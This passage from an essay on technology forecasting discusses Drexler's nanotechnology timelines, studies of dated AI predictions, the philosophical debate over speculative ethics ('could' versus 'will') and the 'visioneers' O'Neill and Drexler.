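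None of this has happened. A defender suggested that if it all happens within another thirty years, Drexler will have been wrong about the timing by only a factor of two. The critic was confident that no more than one item on the list would arrive by then.

Other people made much the same mistake about assemblers. Hal Finney (1999), in *Re: Paths to Uploading*, a message to an internet mailing list, mentioned a forecasting game whose players expected nanotechnology in the early 2020s. Finney thought it would keep running into problems and stay twenty years away, as fusion, AI and space colonies had since the 1950s. So far he has been right about nanotechnology, but he expected the same of AI, and that forecast looks much less accurate now. His forecast about nanotechnology didn't rely on chemistry, so its success isn't evidence about whether assemblers are possible.

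The same applies in reverse to Drexler. How far heat shakes his robotic arm depends on its stiffness and temperature, not on the date he predicted for finishing it. Someone who can check the calculation doesn't need an opinion about his judgement. But nobody can check the parts of *Nanosystems* that he left as black boxes, so readers have to rely partly on how well he judges difficulty there. His dates suggest that he underestimated it. They count most heavily against his view of the path, since a date is largely a guess about how many steps remain and how hard they are.

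Badly predicted dates are so common in some fields that they reveal little about any one author. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts contradicted each other and gave much the same answers as non-experts, most often 15 to 25 years ahead. A popular explanation, which Kevin Kelly named in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, is that people predict the technology they long for will arrive just before they die. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on their collection and found no support for it.

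### From "could" to "will"

Writers often begin by claiming that people could build something and end by assuming that they will. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised this habit in *If and Then* (2007). For example, an ethicist might write that if employers could read workers' thoughts, then we would need new laws to protect workers. The sentence starts with a possibility, but its second half makes the matter seem urgent, so readers feel that mind-reading devices are on their way. Nordmann thought that people have limited ethical concern, and that directing it at imagined machines leaves less for existing problems.

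Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that if ethicists avoided speculative cases, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She is right that waiting until a technology exists can be too late to influence it. Nordmann's complaint about the "then" is still valid, because ethicists can discuss a speculative machine without forgetting that it is speculative.

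One way to satisfy both is to state how likely the danger is. If a danger depends on four developments, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is about 24 per cent. A government could sensibly spend money to guard against a 24 per cent chance of serious harm, but it shouldn't plan as if the harm were certain. A feasibility claim doesn't include these percentages, so the ethicist has to get them elsewhere.

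*Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004) describes how some supporters of nanotechnology use living cells as an existence proof, then move from what could be built to what will be. They argue that cells are full of tiny machines, so such machines are possible; that science progresses, so people will inevitably learn to imitate them; and that the cell's machines remade the Earth, so ours will transform society. Only the first step is about what physics allows. The second is a forecast and the third a prediction about society, and the existence of cells gives little support to either.

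The founders of the Foresight Institute, including Drexler, believed that rapid change from nanotechnology was "a foregone conclusion", according to MIT Technology Review. A transhumanist writer was a little more careful, calling superintelligence and very long lives "seemingly inevitable as long as civilization continues to progress". This claim still assumes that progress leads to these things in particular.

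McCray's history helps explain why the slide is so common. He calls people like O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers" because they did detailed engineering studies of technologies and campaigned for them. They mostly asked whether a technology was possible, and rarely whether anyone needed it or could sell it. Many worked outside the usual research grant system, which freed them from peer review but left them dependent on foundations, rich entrepreneurs and interested members of the public.

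O'Neill was very good at attracting such people. A foundation started by Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, helped pay for a small meeting at Princeton in 1974, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page. O'Neill testified before Congress and appeared on Johnny Carson's talk show. Two admirers founded the L5 Society, named after a point in space where a colony could remain stable. Its members adopted the slogan "L5 in '95", which set a date for what had been a design study. By 1980 dozens of groups that promoted space travel claimed a combined membership of about 40,000. Drexler, then a student at MIT, became one of O'Neill's protégés.

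People who promote a technology can still analyze it correctly, and the stress in O'Neill's cylinder doesn't depend on who calculates it. Without enthusiasts, perhaps nobody would have done these calculations, since neither universities nor companies had much reason to pay for them. The risk of bias is greatest for numbers that outsiders can't derive, such as future costs. O'Neill took his launch prices from NASA, which was trying to persuade Congress to keep paying for the Shuttle.
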